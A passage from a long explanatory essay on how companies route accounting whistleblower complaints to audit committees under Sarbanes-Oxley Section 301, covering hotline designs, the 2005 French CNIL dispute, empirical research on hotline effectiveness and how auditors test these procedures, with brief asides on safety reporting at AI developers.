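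A company can also send serious cases to the chair at once and report the rest in a quarterly summary. Under the *Obligation of the CFO* at Tobii Dynavox, a Swedish company not subject to Section 301, the chief financial officer presents a summary at every ordinary audit committee meeting, and the committee can ask in writing for further investigations. But directors can only ask about what they recognise in the summary. The split also depends on what counts as serious. If a lawyer who works for the company's executives rates a report as minor just after a quarterly meeting, the report waits about three months. A fixed rule, such as sending every report that names an executive to the chair, leaves less to that lawyer's judgement.

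| Design | Who controls what directors see | Wait before directors see it | Main way to lose a valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the chair | Whoever chooses the category at intake | Days | Wrong category, or a chair who does not act |
| Management first | Legal department or chief financial officer | Open-ended unless the company sets a deadline | A manager dismisses it, or the culprit sees it first |
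| Serious cases at once, the rest quarterly | Whoever rates the seriousness | Days, or up to three months | A low rating, then a single line in a summary |

### How few reports concern accounting

People who favor having management screen complaints argue that directors would otherwise receive more than they could handle. The benchmark figures allow a rough check of this claim for a listed company with 10,000 employees.

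Public companies received a median of 1.19 reports per 100 employees in 2025, which is 119 reports a year at a company with 10,000 employees. Accounting, auditing and financial reporting made up 4.0% of reports at the median public company, or about five of the 119. Workplace conduct, which includes harassment, discrimination and disputes over pay, made up 57.7%, or about 69.

The estimate changes somewhat with the benchmark. Across all types of organisation, the median is 1.65 reports per 100 employees and the median accounting share is 4.26%, which gives 165 reports, about seven of them on accounting. Accounting makes up a smaller share of all the reports in the database, 2.28%, because organisations with many reports count for more in that figure. Applying that share to the public-company figure of 119 reports gives about three on accounting. Multiplying one median by another is only an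 approximation, but every combination gives between three and seven accounting reports a year.

At five reports a year, the chair would receive one about every ten weeks, which is not many. Volume is a stronger objection to sending directors every report, as Old Republic does. At the company in the example, directors would then receive more than two a week, most of them about how colleagues treat each other.

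The mix of complaints can mislead a board as well as burden it. In *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee*, the lawyer Frederick Lipman argues that hotlines mainly carry employment grievances, and that some independent directors take the steady traffic as proof that the system works, though little about major fraud comes through it. Littler's *Toward the End of the French Exception* cites a survey from around 2005 in which employment matters made up 60% to 80% of hotline complaints. The audit committee can therefore learn very little from a total of 119 reports about whether accountants trust the hotline.

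An audit committee that has received no accounting reports for a year has good reason to ask how the company has been classifying its reports. If accounting reports arrived at random at an average of 4.8 a year, the company would go a whole year without one less than 1% of the time. Companies differ, but even at an average of three a year, the figure would be about 5%.

### What three reviewers do to a valid concern

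Suppose a valid concern reaches the committee only if the hotline operator, the compliance officer and the general counsel each recognise it and pass it on. Suppose also that each does so with probability 0.8. The probability that it gets through is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. The 0.8 is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement, and it does not imply bad faith. A reviewer who judges four out of five brief, anonymous reports correctly may be doing the job well. With two such reviewers the figure is 64%, and with one it is 80%. To get 80% of valid concerns past three reviewers, each would have to pass on about 93%.

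In 2025, organisations concluded that 46% of the accounting reports they could resolve were at least partly correct. At that rate, the company with 10,000 employees would receive about two valid accounting reports a year. With three reviewers, both reports would reach the committee in about 26% of years, and neither would in about 24%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all look for the same signs, a report that convinces the operator will probably convince the others too, and the chance of getting through is between 51% and 80%. The chance could also be lower than 51%, because the general counsel may see only the compliance officer's summary of the operator's summary, and so have less information than either of them. If a company copies every accounting report to the chair at intake, the reviewers can still do the useful work of sorting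 and checking reports, and can advise the chair, but they cannot stop a report from reaching the chair.

### From investigation to closed file

When reports go directly to the audit committee, its chair can choose the investigator. Otherwise, the general counsel usually does. The investigator is normally internal audit, the company's own lawyers or an outside firm. Tobii Dynavox gives the work to its chief financial officer, who may consult managers not implicated in the report and hire independent accountants. This could work well for a complaint about a clerk's expense claims, but it is a poor arrangement for one about the profit figures, because the chief financial officer is responsible for them. An investigator can also fail to resolve a complaint by answering an easier question than the one it raised, as Vinson & Elkins did with Sherron Watkins's letter at Enron.

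The typical accounting report arrived 15 days after the incident, and the median accounting case stayed open for 40 days in 2025, compared with 28 days for all reports. Together that is nearly two months, long enough for a company to publish quarterly results that contain an incorrect figure.

The investigator's findings then go to the committee, often through the general counsel, who decides how much detail to include. Journal of Accountancy's *Whistleblower Tracking Sheet* (2010) is a simple form that committees can use to follow each complaint. It has spaces for a tracking number, the date, the type of person who complained, a description, the actions taken and the current status (resolved, under investigation, dismissed, withdrawn or pending with no action). Directors who see this form, rather than only quarterly totals, can notice that somebody dismissed complaint number 14 and ask who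 did so and why.

If the accountant was right, the finance department corrects the entries, and the committee takes up any serious error with the external auditor. Management usually decides on discipline, but the committee or the full board should decide when the person responsible is an executive. Of the outcomes organisations recorded for confirmed accounting reports in 2025, 28.8% were departures from the organisation and 10.9% were no action. Taking no action may be reasonable if the error was innocent and small, but it can also mean that the organisation failed to act on a problem it had confirmed.

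The accountant learns the result only if somebody posts it under her case number. Otherwise, she cannot tell whether the committee has hired a law firm or the operator misfiled her report in the first week. She may reasonably assume the worst and write to the SEC.

The company must also decide how long to keep the file. Exide planned to delete personal data after one year, while McDonald's France planned to keep it for up to five years if a report led to disciplinary action. If a company deletes a file early, nobody can connect it to a second accountant's report of the same practice two years later. If it keeps every file, accusations stay on record against people who may have done nothing wrong. The French data protection authority's objections centred on those people, to whom Congress had paid little attention.

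### The French refusals of 2005

On 26 May 2005 the authority, CNIL, refused to authorise the hotlines that McDonald's France and Exide's French subsidiary wanted to run. Exide's plan let any employee in the world telephone or e-mail a service provider in the United States. McDonald's France planned to let about 1,000 mainly white-collar employees write to or fax an ethics officer in the United States. That officer would send the report to the French company's general counsel, who would pass it to the managers concerned. In both schemes, the only recipients Latham & Watkins name are managers.

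CNIL feared an "organized system of denunciation", in Latham & Watkins' translation. It considered the hotlines disproportionate because France already had auditors, labour inspectors and courts to enforce the rules. It also objected that accused employees could not contest the collection of their data if they did not know about it. McDonald's had offered to tell them within two working days and Exide as soon as possible, but CNIL held that both were too late. It thought anonymity made the hotlines worse. Latham & Watkins traced the hostility partly to memories of anonymous denunciations during the Second World War, and criticised CNIL for demanding notice faster than any company could realistically give it.

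The refusals bound only the two companies, but they alarmed other companies with French staff and a US listing. These companies could be delisted for not having a hotline, but having one could break French law. According to its *26e rapport d’activité 2005* (2006), CNIL contacted the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. The SEC replied on 10 August, stressing the flexibility of the American rule and offering to discuss terms. The rule's vagueness makes it hard to enforce, but it also meant the SEC could accept French conditions without changing the rule.

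CNIL adopted guidelines on 10 November and a standard authorisation, called AU-004, on 8 December. A company that met the conditions could now declare its hotline online instead of waiting for individual approval. Under the guidelines it should:

- limit the hotline to accounting, auditing, banking and corruption;
- accept anonymous reports but not encourage them;
- give a dedicated team the job of receiving and handling reports;
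- inform the accused person once it had secured the evidence.

The accused could see the facts alleged and have errors corrected, but could not learn who had made the report.

CNIL insisted that it had not reversed itself, since the guidelines rested on the same principles as the refusals. The US embassy in Paris disagreed, reporting in a cable published as Scoop's *Cnil Unlocks Sox* (2005) that CNIL had bowed to pressure after representatives of about 300 firms complained. Each account is partly right. McDonald's and Exide had invited reports on any breach of the law or of internal rules, far more than Section 301 requires, and the guidelines made companies accept a narrower scope. But CNIL did give way on how soon the accused must be notified. In May it had rejected a delay of two working days, and in November it accepted a delay with no fixed limit, as long as the company was preserving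 evidence.

Hotlines were also disputed in Germany. An earlier embassy cable, also on Scoop, mentions a German decision against a Wal-Mart hotline because the company's works council had not approved its code of conduct. The European Union's data protection authorities used CNIL's documents as their starting point. According to Proskauer's *Whistleblowing Hotlines in Europe Under Sarbanes-Oxley* (2006), their joint opinion was likely to extend the French analysis more widely.

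The settlement's limit on subject matter bears most directly on AI safety. The text of AU-004, as reproduced by the law firm Lexing, originally let a hotline pass on facts outside the permitted subjects if the company's vital interests or its employees' physical or moral integrity were at stake. CNIL later removed an exception to the permitted subjects, according to IAPP's *CNIL revises authorization on whistleblowing hotlines* (2011), and companies using the standard authorisation had to direct all other concerns to managers, human resources or trade unions. An engineer in Paris who doubted a safety test would have had to start with the ordinary chain of command. A later European directive, adopted in 2019, requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal whistleblowing channels, whether or not their shares are listed, as U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when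 establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* explains.

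## How well the procedures have worked

A complaint procedure helps only if employees report what they know, their reports reach independent directors, and the directors act on them. At Enron, Sherron Watkins reported what she knew, but her letter did not reach the directors in time. Researchers know a good deal about whether employees report, less about whether reports reach directors, and very little about what directors do next. Hotline companies and fraud investigators have shared some of their records, but audit committees' discussions usually stay private.

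### Whether employees report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for people who investigate fraud, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audit came next with 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed a little under a quarter of the frauds.

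These figures are only partly relevant to Section 301. About 90% of the cases involved employees stealing or misusing their employer's assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements, though the median loss in those cases was $1 million, compared with $100,000 for theft. Public companies were the victims in only a quarter of the cases.

The survey also leaves out every fraud that nobody detected. It measures the share of known frauds that tips exposed, not the chance that an employee who sees a fraud will report it. Employees could keep quiet about nine frauds in ten and tips would still be the most common means of detection, as long as auditors and managers missed even more.

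Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median fraud loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The channel may explain some of the difference, but an organisation that pays for a hotline probably also spends more on internal audit and other controls.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied larger frauds at listed companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed weak cases, including those that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, almost none of which a court had ruled on. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who had first brought it to light. Share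 prices fell about 20% on average around the dates they identified for these revelations, which suggests that they usually got the dates right.

In about a third of the cases, the company had disclosed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues excluded these cases and divided up the other 152.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
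|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| External auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees accounted for the largest share, but 17% of 152 is only about 26 cases. Enron is not among them because the study aimed to credit whoever set each scandal in motion, and for Enron it chose the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* over Watkins. The same rule would exclude an employee whose complaint an audit committee received and ignored. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often employees report inside their companies.

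External auditors can inspect the accounts, but they exposed fewer of these frauds than employees did, and they had a commercial reason to hesitate. Half of the auditors that exposed a client's fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors when somebody else exposed the fraud.

Money also seems to influence whether employees expose fraud. Under a federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The Section 301 procedure offers no reward, and employees who report can suffer serious harm. In this research, 82% of named employees alleged that they had suffered for exposing a fraud. In 45% of the employee cases, the person did not come forward by name.

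Dyck and colleagues also looked for changes after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%, but they found no evidence that the Act's protection for employees had any effect. This is a poor test of the complaint procedure, because most listed companies were not required to have one until 2004, the last year of the sample. A procedure that worked could also keep frauds out of the sample, since a committee that stops a fraud early may leave shareholders with nothing to sue over.

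Employees use company hotlines heavily, but mostly for matters other than accounting. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The hotline company NAVEX supplied the data, without names or the text of the reports. Human resources matters, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9% of the reports. Accounting and financial concerns, the only kind for which Congress had required a channel, made up 0.7%, or fewer than 14 reports per company on average over the whole period.

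The accounting share of internal reports fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act created rewards for people who went to the SEC. This fits the worry that the rewards draw accounting concerns away from internal channels. But the share can also fall because other kinds of reports increase, and total reporting has grown. NAVEX reported that the median number of reports per employee reached a record in 2025, nearly 5% above the previous two years.

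Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, cites 2018 SEC figures showing that 83% of whistleblowers had raised their concern internally before going to the authorities. The company's response, or lack of one, may have led them to report externally.

When few reports arrive, directors may not know whether employees have nothing to report or don't know about the hotline. Soltes (2018) gives an example in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, an earlier version of the same research. When the media company 21st Century Fox faced claims that it had ignored misconduct by a television host, it answered that nobody had ever reported him on its anonymous hotline. People familiar with the company told the *New York Times* that they had heard no discussion of a hotline there. Fox replied that it had offered one for more than a decade but had only recently started to highlight it.

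Asking employees would help to show how well the procedures work, but many companies don't. Australia's corporate regulator reviewed company whistleblower programs in December 2025 and found that 58% of the companies had not asked employees in the past year for their views on the program or on speaking up (ASIC, 2025).

### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch also asked whether companies that receive more reports later face fewer lawsuits and fines. They reasoned that such companies should face more if many reports simply reflect many problems, but fewer if reports help managers fix problems early.

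The two researchers found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in both. Their 2018 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, which is a fairly ordinary difference. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

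The link between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits is a correlation, and good management could explain it. A company that treats its staff fairly, obeys the law and encourages people to speak up will probably have more reports and fewer lawsuits than one that does none of these things, even if nobody ever reads the reports. Other results make this explanation plausible. Companies that used their hotlines more tended to be older and more profitable. Companies used them less if their rules protected managers from shareholders, or if their profits depended more on discretionary accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can adjust and that researchers treat as a rough sign of manipulation.

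Stubben and Welch dealt with part of this problem. Their regressions control for profitability and other measured company characteristics, so differences in these should not by themselves produce the result. They also measured lawsuits in the years after the reports, which makes it less likely that the lawsuits caused the change in reporting. Finally, they found no evidence that heavy internal use went with more reports to regulators, as it might if both reflected serious misconduct.

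A regression cannot control for a quality that nobody has measured, such as managers' honesty. A cleaner test would compare similar companies with and without a hotline, which is difficult because Congress required every listed company to have one. Researchers can compare companies with heavy and light hotline use, but companies influence how much their hotlines are used.

Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with accounting. More than half of the reports concerned human resources, so the benefit could come mainly from resolving disputes with employees before they sue. Stubben and Welch also describe a system that alerts management, so their results reflect what managers do with information, whereas Section 301 exists for cases in which management is the problem.

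The research gives directors good reason not to treat a rising number of reports as bad news. A chief executive rewarded for a low number can easily achieve it by no longer telling employees about the hotline. The same would apply to safety reports at an AI developer.

### A field test of company hotlines

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, contacted the hotlines himself. He drew a random sample of 250 companies from 685 large and medium-sized US companies and prepared four messages that experienced compliance officers had judged realistic. He sent the messages to nearly all of the companies in random order over two months in 2017.

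One of the four messages described a manager holding back invoices. Another said the sender's local council member wanted to use the company's car park for a school event, and that the council might later decide a zoning question affecting the company. The third was about a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and the fourth was about a manager who gave a client's work to employees who drank with him. Each message asked the company what to do, so Soltes could see whether anyone answered.

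He had planned to telephone some of the hotlines, but operators recorded the same story so differently that the report the company received depended heavily on who answered. He used web forms and e-mail instead, and called the telephone lines only to check that they worked.

Soltes found that 20% of companies had at least one obstacle to reporting. Some phone lines were disconnected, some e-mails bounced, and some web links led to the wrong page. At one company, the employee who answered told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous e-mail line accepted messages only from the company's own e-mail accounts. Most obstacles were more ordinary, and an employee who met a broken link could often try another route, though someone already nervous about reporting may not try again.

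These failures can be unintentional. Soltes suggests that many hotlines worked when companies set them up but deteriorated because nobody checked them. In his 2018 version, companies that a statistical model rated as less likely to have weak accounting controls were more likely to have obstacles. He thought fewer people might use the hotline at such companies, which would give the companies fewer chances to discover that it was broken.

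Soltes also read how each company described its hotline. Of the 250 companies, 33 (13%) discouraged anonymity. Companies with more recent regulatory violations or a higher predicted risk of weak controls were more likely to do so. Soltes set a low bar for discouragement, counting even statements that employees may remain anonymous but are encouraged to identify themselves. A company could have an honest reason for saying this, because an investigator can learn more from someone who will answer questions. A multinational that followed the French guidelines on anonymous reports could also have been counted.

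Most companies answered the messages that got through, but about 10% did not respond within two weeks, Soltes's cutoff for a timely response. Companies closed or ignored 7.5% of the messages about invoices and a little over 11% of those about the rally and the drinking. Soltes concluded in the earlier version that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore reports.

The quality of the answers varied more than their speed. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more details, and they split almost evenly between allowing it and forbidding it. Some companies warned of possible financial fraud in the invoices, while others considered them ordinary cash management. Either could be right, depending on whether the company had recorded the expense when it fell due. Most asked for more information, and some consulted senior finance staff,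 but two referred the matter to human resources, as if it were a disagreement with a supervisor. Soltes also found that people who signed their names called the matter serious in about 18% of their answers, compared with 4% for unsigned answers.

These messages were easy to handle because none accused a chief financial officer of fraud and a prompt reply required very little of the company. Soltes sent no further information, for legal and practical reasons, so he could not tell whether any company would have investigated properly. His sample also left out small listed companies, whose hotlines may be worse.

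His method is still useful because anyone can repeat it. He proposed that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one. A director could make the same call, and at an AI developer, a member of the safety committee could submit a test report about a model evaluation and see when it reached the committee.

### Whether reports reach directors

Soltes's messages went to ethics and compliance offices, and Stubben and Welch counted how often management reviewed reports. Neither project recorded whether a director saw any of the messages or reports. The closest evidence is ACFE's survey of fraud examiners, which found that after a fraud was discovered, organisations informed management in 64% of cases, the board in 25% and an independent audit committee in 13%. In at least 62% of cases, therefore, they informed neither the board nor the committee.

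Those percentages don't measure how often organisations hid fraud from their directors. Most of the cases were thefts, half of them involved losses of about $104,000 or less, and a board has no reason to discuss every false expense claim. Many of the victims were private companies, government bodies or charities, to which Section 301 does not apply. A separate count of accounting frauds at listed companies would be much more useful. The survey does show that an organisation can confirm a fraud without telling its directors, so a rising number of tips doesn't guarantee that directors know any more than before.

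Many employees also bypass the formal channel. Among those who told somebody directly, 32% went to their own supervisor, the most common choice.

A report may not be properly investigated even when nobody has a motive to suppress it. The forensic audit manager of ADT, a home security company, described such a case in a *Fraud Magazine* account that Soltes quotes. The company's ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately, and the people handling them did not talk to other departments. ADT later discovered a theft scheme that more than seven employees had mentioned in reports recorded by the hotline over two years. The scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and the manager thought that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

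The same kind of failure had far more serious consequences at Wells Fargo, where employees fraudulently created accounts for customers. Numerous callers to the bank's ethics line described the practice, but officers took no steps to follow up or limit it, according to Soltes, who cites the independent directors' investigation report of April 2017. Some of the callers said that the bank dismissed them.

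A critic of Section 301 could fairly say that the bank's employees would have been safer without the line. They reported misconduct, and some said they lost their jobs for it, while the misconduct continued. The officers who received the warnings needed to act on them or pass them to someone who would. A campaign to encourage more reports would not have addressed that problem, and the episode does not show that employees were too frightened or indifferent to speak.

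The wording of Section 301 may not have helped, because it covers accounting and auditing, and a call about an account the customer never asked for can look like a matter of sales discipline. A compliance officer who treats each call as one dishonest salesperson may reasonably decide that the audit committee doesn't need to hear about it. Many similar calls are much harder to explain away, but somebody has to count them and give directors the total. A safety committee at an AI developer could face the same difficulty if several engineers separately reported shortened tests and a manager resolved each complaint as a scheduling dispute.

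### What directors do with the reports

*Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment that once seemed to offer direct evidence about audit committees. It reported asking 83 experienced committee members to assess an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. Some supposedly read an anonymous allegation and others one from a known source, and the threat to the directors' own reputations also varied. The article suggested that anonymous reports might be less effective.

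The journal retracted the article in 2015. James Hunton had generated the data and, when asked, provided nothing to show that they were valid. His former employer, Bentley University, had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. His co-author Jacob Rose told Retraction Watch that he had requested the retraction after reading the university's report (*Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction*, 2015). The article is therefore no evidence either way on whether directors discount anonymous complaints or treat them fairly.

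Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, studied a related group, the heads of companies' internal audit departments. These executives rated anonymous reports as significantly less credible than reports from named people. They also found allegations that someone had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls less believable, but assigned more resources to investigating them.

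Heads of internal audit are not directors, but they often investigate complaints or advise on them, so their opinions can reach the committee. Some scepticism about an anonymous complaint is sensible when nobody can question the source. It becomes a problem if the investigator does less work on the complaint because it is anonymous and then reports finding little to support it. A committee can guard against this by asking what the investigator checked before asking for the conclusion.

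There is no reliable figure for how often directors act well. Success usually leaves no public record, because a committee that corrects a small error before publication has nothing to announce. Dyck and colleagues recognised this problem in their own sample and thought internal governance prevented and corrected far more fraud than their cases showed. WorldCom's audit committee is a rare public example of a prompt response, known only because the misstatement was already enormous. Failures are more likely to end in lawsuits and inquiries, so a collection of famous cases will make directors look worse than they are.

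At MiMedx, a company that sells tissue grafts, the audit committee cleared management of allegations after reviewing them, but a later inquiry found misconduct. Even when a complaint gets past the executives, directors still have to find out whether it is true, and much of the evidence is in documents that managers control and in the memories of people who work for them. A review can also go wrong because its scope is too narrow, as Vinson & Elkins's review did at Enron.

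A review that wrongly finds no problem can do more harm than no review. Managers can cite it to the next employee who objects, and directors may be reluctant to reopen an allegation they have already looked into. Enron's officers similarly cited their law firm's preliminary findings when they told the board about Watkins's letter.

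## How external auditors assess the procedures

Every year, a listed company's external auditor must ask managers and the audit committee what complaints they have received about the accounts and what they did about them. If the managers know of a complaint and the committee does not, the auditor has found the failure Section 301 is meant to prevent. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls over the accounts, and the complaint procedure can affect that opinion. But the auditor does not certify the hotline itself, and a company can receive a favourable opinion even if nobody has tested whether its hotline works.

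### Which companies need an opinion on their controls

Internal control over financial reporting means the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's published accounts are reliable. For example, a company may bar its finance department from recording a sale until the warehouse confirms that the goods have left. Such controls guard against arithmetic mistakes and misapplied accounting rules as well as fraud, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019).

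Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess these controls every year. At larger companies, the U.S. Code also requires the external auditor to "attest to, and report on" that assessment as part of the annual audit. "Emerging growth companies", a category for fairly new listed companies below a revenue limit, need only management's assessment. FindLaw's *Management assessment of internal controls* sets out the same exemption for companies too small to count as "accelerated filers", a status based mainly on revenue and the value of publicly held shares.

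In May 2026 the SEC proposed to widen these exemptions. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that about 81% of the US companies in its analysis would not need the auditor's opinion under the proposal. He favoured simpler categories but objected to making an exemption meant for small and new companies the norm. Accounting firms have a financial reason to resist, since more than $400 million of their fees is at stake, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Exempt companies would still need a complaint procedure, and their auditors would still ask about complaints when auditing the accounts, but investors would lose the outside opinion on whether the surrounding controls work.

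Section 404 generally does not apply to privately held companies, whose auditors follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs. The institute's standards board approved a new standard on auditors' responsibilities for fraud in August 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*).

### The hotline's place among the controls

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to regulate auditors, writes the standards for audits of listed companies. Its standard on auditing controls, *AS 2201*, requires the auditor to judge them by the same recognised framework that management used. Most US companies use the framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and finance associations.

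COSO divides internal control into five components. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, which covers how auditors assess the risk of a misstatement, uses the same five:

- the control environment, meaning the conduct of the people in charge and the board's oversight of them;
- risk assessment;
- information and communication;
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations;
- monitoring of the other controls.

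A complaint procedure belongs to more than one component of internal control. COSO's framework describes whistleblower hotlines as separate lines of communication for when the normal ones fail. The audit committee's handling of the reports is part of the control environment, which the auditor must evaluate in every audit of controls. The auditor considers whether the board or audit committee understands its responsibility for financial reporting and exercises it. If the committee has never asked to see a complaint, that is some evidence that it does not.

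The hotline affects the accounts only indirectly. The warehouse rule prevents a particular error, whereas a hotline makes it more likely that somebody will report the finance department for ignoring the rule. An auditor therefore can't treat a good hotline as a substitute for testing how the company records its sales, though a bad one may be a reason to do more of that testing.

COSO's framework also covers a company's operations and its compliance with the law, but the auditor's opinion covers only financial reporting. Most hotline reports concern harassment, pay and similar matters, so they have little bearing on that opinion. The same would be true of a report about the safety of an AI model, unless the problem affected the accounts, for example by exposing the developer to a large fine.

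### What the auditor asks

Under AS 2110, the auditor asks management whether it has received "tips or complaints regarding the company's financial reporting", including any from the audit committee's whistleblower program, and how it responded. The auditor asks the committee or its chair the same question, and asks internal auditors whether they know of any alleged or suspected fraud. The auditor also chooses others to question, such as in-house lawyers or staff who record complex transactions. The compliance officer who triages hotline reports is an obvious candidate, although the standard does not mention that job.

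Asking management and the audit committee the same question is useful because their answers may conflict. If the compliance officer remembers three accounting complaints and the committee's chair remembers none, the auditor must get evidence to explain the difference. When deciding how far to trust management's answers, the auditor must also consider that managers are often best placed to commit fraud. Comparing answers won't reveal a complaint that a manager hides from both the auditor and the committee, because the manager's and the committee's answers will agree.

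The auditor sometimes hears of a complaint before the directors do. The PCAOB's *AS 1301*, on communications with audit committees, requires the auditor to tell the committee about accounting or auditing complaints it learns of during the audit, and what it found when it looked into them. An accountant who confides in an auditor therefore has another way to reach the directors, through someone who does not work for management. But the auditor has not promised her anonymity, and Section 806 does not name external auditors among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

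The auditor should not assume that a complaint is true. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, on fraud, notes that an employee may be mistaken or may make a false allegation for unknown reasons. Once there is evidence that fraud may exist, however, the auditor should tell an appropriate level of management, even if the amount is trivial. The auditor should report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee.

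### Testing the design and the operation

Auditors cannot establish that a control works just by asking people how it works. AS 2201 distinguishes between deficiencies in design and in operation. A control is deficient in design if it would miss its purpose even if everyone followed it, as with a procedure that sends every accounting complaint to the chief financial officer. A well-designed control is deficient in operation if it does not run as written, or if the person running it lacks the authority or skill to do so. An example is a compliance officer who does not forward complaints to the chair as the procedure requires.

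Auditors can often check a control's design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from beginning to end and question the people who handle it. For a hotline, they would follow one report from the telephone call to the committee's papers. AS 2201 does not prescribe tests for complaint procedures, but it ranks four kinds of evidence about controls in general, all of which could apply to a hotline.

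| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | How an auditor could use it on a hotline |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the compliance officer how she sorts reports |
| Observation | Watch her classify and forward one |
| Inspection of documents | Compare the complaint log with the committee's papers and minutes |
| Re-performance | Classify a sample again, or submit a test report and see where it goes |

Submitting a test report is essentially what Eugene Soltes did in his field test. An auditor may do it but does not have to.

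Auditors also come across complaints in documents they read for other reasons. The PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), a summary by the regulator's staff, mentions the minutes of the board and its committees, letters from regulators and lawyers, legal expenses, and matters that arise in the company's compliance work. An unexplained bill from an outside law firm, for instance, might be the first sign of an internal investigation. The summary does not mention the complaint log, but an auditor needs the log to find lost complaints, because the minutes show only what reached the committee.

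Testing is harder when an outside company runs the hotline, because some of the evidence is on that company's premises. When an outside firm runs part of a client's financial information system, AS 2201 lets the auditor use another auditor's report on that firm. A report that describes the firm's controls without testing them is not evidence that they work. It makes sense to apply the same caution to reports on hotline companies.

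### How auditors grade a deficiency

When auditors find a deficiency, they grade it by the misstatement it could allow. The most serious grade is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to investors. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting. Auditors call anything less severe than that a deficiency.

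The auditor grades a deficiency by how likely the control is to miss a misstatement, how large the misstatement could be, and whether another control would catch it, regardless of whether a misstatement has happened. Even one material weakness requires an adverse opinion, which is a public statement that the company's controls are not effective. The auditor reports lesser deficiencies inside the company.

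AS 2201 lists four indicators of a material weakness, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee is one of them. The others are fraud of any size by senior management, the correction of a material error in published accounts, and a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed.

The committee's oversight is on this list because managers run most controls and can therefore override them. A chief financial officer who wants January's sales in December's figures can tell a subordinate to ignore the warehouse rule, but cannot give orders to the audit committee. If the committee is passive, the company may have no check left that the chief financial officer does not control. AS 2401 likewise treats weak oversight as giving managers an opportunity for fraud.

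An auditor who concludes that the committee's oversight is ineffective must say so in writing to the full board. This takes some courage, because the committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and can replace it.

### A log of 40 complaints

Suppose a company's procedure requires the compliance officer to send every accounting complaint to the chair of the audit committee within five days. The chair tells the auditor that none arrived this year. The auditor asks for the log and finds 40 complaints, 37 about workplace matters and three about the accounts. The compliance officer closed those three without telling the chair.

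One of the three complaints is that a salesman claimed the same $900 of expenses twice. Another is that a warehouse miscounted stock worth $200,000. The third is that the finance department recorded $6 million of January's sales in December on the chief financial officer's orders. The auditor treats misstatements of $5 million or more as material.

The written procedure is sound, so this is a deficiency in operation. The duty to tell the chair applied only to the three accounting complaints, and the officer told the chair about none of them. The failure rate is therefore 100%, rather than 7.5% (3 in 40). AS 2201 allows for an occasional lapse in a control that otherwise works, but that allowance does not apply here.

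The auditor then considers what misstatements the failure could allow. These could exceed the total of the three amounts, because the same officer might have held back a complaint about a much larger sum. The risk would remain even if the $6 million allegation turned out to be false, since the next one might be true. But the company has other controls over its sales. If internal audit compares December's sales with the shipping records every year, and the auditor's tests show that this check would catch a $5 million error, a material misstatement is much less likely to go undetected.

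| What the auditor finds | Probable grade | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|
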